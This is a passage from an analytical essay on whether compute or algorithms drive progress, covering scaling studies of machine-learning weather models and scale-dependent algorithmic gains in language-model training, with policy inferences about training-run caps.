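| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 times | 1.7% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7 times | 3.4% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 times | 1.0% |
| SFNO (NVIDIA) | 0.34 | 2.2 times | 1.0% |

The speeds for Pangu-Weather and SFNO exclude delays in loading data. Memory access limits GraphCast's speed, as it does for multigrid.

Which network is best depends on how long the training lasts. GraphCast had the lowest loss after training on 30 terabytes of data, but Aurora had the lowest after 100, so a researcher with a small budget would have found Aurora worse than GraphCast.

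At a fixed compute budget, training for longer generally reduced the loss more than making the network larger. Wide networks, which keep more numbers at each location, also performed better than deep ones, which have more layers. GraphCast and SFNO did well even with a single layer. Yu and colleagues suggest that the change in weather over six hours is close to linear, meaning roughly proportional to differences in the starting state.

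These results cover only the early part of training. The largest runs used about 10¹⁸ flops, around a thousandth of GraphCast's training compute, so they don't show where the improvement stops.

### Where extra compute stops helping

Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, went much further with a single design. Their network, a Swin Transformer, divides the world map into 64,800 patches of 1° by 1°. Each layer combines information between patches in the same 9° by 18° window. The windows shift in alternate layers, so information gradually spreads around the globe.

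Training normally begins with large adjustments to the parameters and makes these adjustments smaller on a schedule that fits the planned length of the run, so each compute budget needs its own run. Subramanian and colleagues kept the size of the adjustments constant and shrank it only over the last 5% of training. To reach a larger budget, they resumed from the point before the shrinking. This gave lower losses than the standard schedule and let them study 15 network sizes with about 4,000 GPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of what Yu and colleagues used.

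They trained on hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016, about 333,000 samples. At each of several budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ flops, they compared small networks trained for a long time with large ones trained briefly. The best size lay in between, and the loss at that size followed

loss ∝ C^(−0.217)

where C is the training compute. Ten times more compute cuts the loss by 39% and the forecast error by 22%. The best way to spend it is on a network with 3.8 times as many parameters that trains on 2.7 times as many samples. The gains vary by quantity. The loss for pressure and geopotential (the height of pressure surfaces) falls about twice as fast as the loss for humidity, measured by the exponent.

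A network with 204 million parameters, trained with 6 × 10¹⁹ flops, beat HRES and roughly matched GraphCast, though it did worse on temperature near the ground. Subramanian and colleagues estimated by counting operations that GraphCast's training took about 10²¹ flops. That is 5% of what its chips could have done in four weeks, and about a seventh of the estimate obtained by assuming one-third utilisation. Their network took 8.4 × 10¹⁹ flops, about a twelfth as many, including a final stage of training on multi-step forecasts. It forecasts 71 quantities at each point, compared with GraphCast's 227, which probably explains some of the difference.

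The trend broke down when Subramanian and colleagues trained a 385-million-parameter network with 3 × 10²⁰ flops and a 1.24-billion-parameter network with 2.25 × 10²¹. Both had higher losses than predicted. The larger one used 75 times as much compute as a 115-million-parameter network with a loss of 0.0068, so the formula predicts a loss of about 0.0027, but the actual loss levelled off near 0.005.

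The larger network had gone through the same 38 years of weather about 14 times. Its loss came close to the prediction on the training data but not on new data, a sign that it was memorising particular weather. Making memorisation harder narrowed the gap between the two losses but left the loss on new data slightly worse, at about 0.006. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the limited amount of data is the most likely cause, although they couldn't rule out that better training settings might have helped.

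This result applies to one kind of network trained to make single forecasts on a 0.25° grid. A finer grid or a model that forecasts probabilities might benefit from more compute. WeatherNext 3 improved with far more training compute, but it was also trained on data beyond ERA5, so its improvement doesn't contradict the idea that data were the limit.

Supercomputers will produce more reanalysis data. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report that ECMWF has begun making a successor to ERA5 that covers more than 75 years. But every reanalysis reconstructs the same history, and there are far fewer observations from the decades before weather satellites.

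### Forecasts of up to ten days

A low six-hour loss is useful only if it leads to better forecasts several days ahead. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) used the same network design and range of compute budgets and measured forecast error up to 240 hours ahead for 2018 to 2022.

More compute reduced the error at every lead time, but by a smaller proportion as the forecasts got longer, with the exponent moving towards zero. The formula also fitted longer forecasts less well, and the fit was worst at around 190 to 200 hours. The overall averages don't show the large differences between quantities. For example, the amount of training data was no longer a good predictor of the error in low-level north–south winds at lead times beyond about 180 hours.

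Extra compute can still improve long forecasts even when the exponent shrinks. Suppose small errors double every two days and can't exceed 100, the error of a random guess. Two forecasts that start with errors of 2 and 1 have errors of about 39 and 24 after ten days, and 95 and 91 after twenty. The ratio falls from 2 towards 1, but the better forecast stays two days ahead. Gains in lead time would be a better measure of the benefit of extra compute.

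Subramanian and colleagues also saw ten-day errors begin to level off when they used the most compute. Errors at long lead times therefore probably level off for two reasons: they grow chaotically, and there is too little new weather data to learn from.

### Two readings of the case

On one reading, the case supports the compute-scarcity hypothesis. For decades, centres with some of the world's largest computers improved their forecasts by about a day per decade. Newcomers with small training budgets then used new methods to beat them within a few years. Compute constrained at least one team, Pangu-Weather's, which ran out of budget during training.

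However, developers can use little compute without being short of it. Google, Huawei and Microsoft own some of the largest computing facilities in the world, and Subramanian and colleagues worked at national laboratories with large supercomputers. If their results hold for other networks, a developer with only ERA5 would gain little from using more than about 10²⁰ flops on an efficient model. Data, rather than compute, would then be the binding constraint, and large algorithmic gains under those conditions count against the binding-constraint version of the hypothesis.

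The other reading is that the leap needed decades of compute-rich simulation. The networks learned from ERA5 and start their forecasts from 4D-Var analyses, both of which came from that work. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, 2020) reports that forecasts from ERA5's analyses gained up to a day of skill over those from its predecessor, ERA-Interim, which used an older system and an 80 km grid. The quality of the training data therefore depends heavily on progress in physics-based forecasting. But weather centres had reanalyses for years before anyone trained a successful network on them, so inherited data can't be the whole explanation.

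ECMWF probably had enough computing power to train the network well before 2022. Training its 204 million parameters took about six hours on 32 A100s, or 2.2 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations at the GPUs' rated speed. The XC-30 could have done that in about 18 hours at its own rated speed, or in about two weeks at a twentieth of it. Before 2016, ECMWF lacked ERA5 and the network designs rather than computing power. This weakens the idea that a shortage of compute led to the new method, though finding a good design takes many more runs than training the final one.

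Training the same network on ERA-Interim and on ERA5 would help show how much machine-learning weather models owe to the extra compute behind ERA5. Both versions would use the same resolution and years of data, and start their forecasts from the same operational analyses. If the network trained on ERA-Interim forecast nearly as well, the extra compute would have mattered little, and more of the credit would go to the machine-learning methods. If it lost most of a day of forecast skill, the inheritance from ERA5 would matter a great deal.

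The other experiment is to train a network on observations alone, with no reanalysis as a target or a starting point. HealDA doesn't meet this condition because it learned from ERA5. If such a network matched the best current models with a similar training budget, the leap could have been made from observations without physics-based simulations. Until one does, the inheritance reading is better supported, because every leading model described here depends on ECMWF's simulations for its training data, its starting state or both.

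## Algorithmic gains that grow with scale in language-model training

How much a better algorithm helps can depend on how much compute its user has. In Yu and colleagues' tests of weather networks, GraphCast beat Aurora after short training but lost to it after longer training. Multigrid's advantage over banded elimination also grows with the size of the grid, in proportion to n⁴. Researchers have now measured gains that depend on scale in language models, the networks behind chatbots.

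### The 22,000-fold estimate

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5%, and a loss of 1.9 to 15%. In this section, the algorithmic gain is the reduction in training compute needed to reach the same loss.

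Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to 230 published systems and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The total gain is usually quoted as a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Those dates are approximate, because halving every eight months for 11 years would give a factor of about 93,000, and reaching 22,000 would take only nine and a half years.

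Estimates of algorithmic gains usually assume that better software shifts the curve of performance against compute by the same factor for small and large models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also assumes this, and leaves to future work the possibility that new methods change the curve's slope.

### What small experiments recover

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. They started with ablations, which replace one modern component of a system with its older version and measure how much more compute the system then needs. Their model had only 3.6 million parameters, and they compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

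Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function saved a factor of 1.17. Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer saved a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step saved a factor of 1.09. A newer optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, saved a factor of 1.67. Using different schedules for shrinking these adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

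The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the switch to the Transformer described below, implies a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the complete modern system needed only 7.9 times less compute than the old one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T and make the modern engine look more important than it is.

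For improvements they could not test at this size, they took estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These multiply to 9.6 and bring the overall total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Two changes whose gains widen

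The largest change in this period was the replacement of the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, by the Transformer, which compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. They then fitted

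loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

where C is the training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can beat, since text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer built to a 2017-style recipe and 0.093 for a modern one. The Transformer's loss therefore falls faster as compute grows. The small difference between the two Transformers suggests that the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

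The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into the model. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with the more even "Chinchilla" split. Using a published formula for the loss, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that switching to the Chinchilla split gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ flops and 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² flops, the scale they use for 2023.

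At that scale, their extrapolation gives a factor of 352 for the switch to the Transformer, 3.7 for the Chinchilla split and 2.6 for everything else, about 3,360 in total. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave a total of 6,930, which a revision of the same work roughly halved.

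Ho and colleagues had put the Transformer's gain at 7.2, or about 20% of all algorithmic progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from where each team measured the gain.

### The gain as a power of compute

The fitted curves give a formula for the gain. Suppose the old method's loss, above the minimum, is A × C^(−a) and the new method's is B × C^(−b). Setting the two equal shows how much compute the old method needs to match a new one trained with compute C, and dividing by C gives

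gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows without limit.

The gain for Poisson's equation has the same form. Multigrid's work is proportional to n³, so n grows as the cube root of compute, C, and a gain of n⁴ grows as C^(4/3). For the 2017-style Transformer and the LSTM, the exponent b/a − 1 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33. Ten times more compute therefore multiplies multigrid's gain by about 22 and the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.1.

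The table uses the formula with the fitted values of A and B, which are 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the Transformer. The algorithmic share is based on a hardware gain of 32, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for ten years of Moore's law.

| Transformer's training compute (flops) | Gain over the LSTM | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.5 | 35% |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 | 49% |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 | 59% |
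| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400 | 68% |
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 75% |

The share more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although neither algorithm changes. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would appear to make rapid algorithmic progress every year when measured against the LSTM. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, makes this point about the estimate of one halving every eight months. The last row is as artificial as banded elimination on a huge grid, since nobody would train an LSTM with 26,000 times the compute of a frontier model.

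The gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM would need 1,400 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² flops. But a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² flops using only about 230 times less compute, because the comparison is then at a higher loss, where the curves are closer together. The Poisson comparison avoids this problem by fixing n for both methods.

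The choice of baseline matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

### Sorting innovations by how they scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help by a similar factor at low and high compute, from compute-dependent ones. The latter help mainly at high compute and have little effect, or even do harm, at low compute.

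Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a stable range, is their example of compute independence. It let a small 2016 network train in about 60% of the usual steps, a 1.67-fold gain, and large models still use it or something similar. Multi-query attention is one of their compute-dependent examples. In a Transformer, several "heads" compare tokens in parallel, and each normally stores its own data about the earlier text. Multi-query attention makes the heads share this data. In the original tests this hardly changed training time, but it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. The memory saving matters more for larger models and longer texts.

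Multi-query attention scales in a different sense from the Transformer, because its advantage is in running a model, not training one. Its gain is about 1 by the measure Gundlach and colleagues use.

To test the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at two sizes for 50,000 steps each. They scored each method by how many fewer steps it needed to reach the plain model's final loss.

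| Change | Class | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both independent changes, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

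Neither compute-dependent method showed a gain at either size, though both did better on the larger model, as predicted. The compute-independent gains shrank on the larger model, and the combined gain fell by almost half, which is odd for changes that should help equally at any scale. With only two sizes tested, this could be noise.

The reported gains are also inconsistent with the paper's definition. On the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the plain model, which implies gains of at least 1, but the reported gains are below 1. The experiment is weak support for the classification, and the scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers are better evidence.

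Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes the same work and suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure seems to come from comparing raw factors. On a logarithmic scale, the share is 84 to 87%, based on the team's estimated factors of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts and 3.5 for the compute-independent changes.

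### Do researchers need large machines to find these methods?

If a method helps only with a lot of compute, researchers with small machines may discard it. Josephson therefore expects developers with more compute to find more of the important methods. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed although few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that today's "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of high-end chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago.

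The Chinchilla correction fits Hanson's account of methods that become worthwhile as machines grow. At 10²⁰ flops, the old recipe was nearly as good as the corrected one. Finding the error took many expensive training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers corrected it fairly soon after it began to matter.

The Transformer fits this pattern less well. By the fitted curves, it breaks even with the LSTM at about 3 × 10¹² flops, which a modern chip can perform in a fraction of a second. If that is right, the Transformer would have helped on almost any machine of the previous decade, but no one had thought of it yet. However, Sanderson and colleagues cite a study that found LSTMs more efficient at small scales, so the break-even point is uncertain.

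### Objections to the scaling result

The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which, according to Epoch AI, used at most 10¹⁸ flops, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Even the table's 29-fold gain at 10¹⁷ flops compares the Transformer with an LSTM that would need about 30 times the compute of any the team trained. Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the loss at 10¹⁶ flops held fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million with the coefficient A held fixed.

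One comparison outside their experiments suggests that the formula overestimates the gain. According to Sanderson and colleagues, a 2017 Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ flops did at least as well at translation as an earlier system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. That is a 23-fold gain, while the formula gives about 90-fold at the same compute. This doesn't refute the result, because translation is a different task and the earlier systems were better than a plain LSTM.

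The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

The target of 22,000 is also uncertain, since Epoch AI gives a 95% range of 1.5- to 64-fold a year for the estimate by Ho and colleagues. At 1.5-fold a year, the gain over nine and a half years would be about 50, which the small-scale factors could explain without any scale dependence. Coming within a factor of 6.5 of 22,000 is therefore weak evidence of scale dependence, and the measured difference between the slopes is better evidence.

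Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, attribute more of the gain to data. They trained models with the typical recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 on the typical public data of each year, using up to 10¹⁹ flops, and scored them on easy question-answering tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two factors. They expect that some recipe gains appear only at larger scales, and that the gain from better data may shrink with scale because large models can learn from poor text without losing much.

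For mixture-of-experts models, Gundlach and colleagues probably err in the other direction, undercounting scale-dependent progress. They didn't train any such models and used a constant gain of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research group Forethought, cites two studies of how these models scale. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² flops and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰. Although the estimates disagree badly, in both studies the gain keeps growing with scale.

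### What Forethought infers

Forethought uses an earlier version of the figures, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ flops, the gain would have been 155-fold, and the doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of about 7. The switch to the Transformer still accounts for nearly all of that smaller gain.

Forethought thinks the evidence is mixed on whether algorithmic progress would nearly stop if compute stopped growing. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, which is a reason to expect slow progress in future. But if each level of compute makes a different set of methods useful, the past is a poor guide to what remains to be found at higher levels. The findings can therefore support either side in the debate about a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems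 rapidly improve AI software without more hardware. Epoch AI's author leans towards thinking such an explosion is less likely than before, though he doesn't rule it out.

Forethought draws firmer conclusions about policy. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs and also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If much of that fall came from larger runs, a cap would work better than its supporters assumed, and restricting research would be less necessary. Other proposals would let training runs grow while slowing the search for algorithms. That looks harder, because scale-dependent methods become more obvious as compute grows. Forethought gives the example that if the Transformer were still undiscovered in 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

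These inferences rest on the loss in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Much recent progress has come from later training on problems with checkable answers. Forethought suspects that this kind of training also depends on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but it knows of no study that has measured the gain at different levels of compute.
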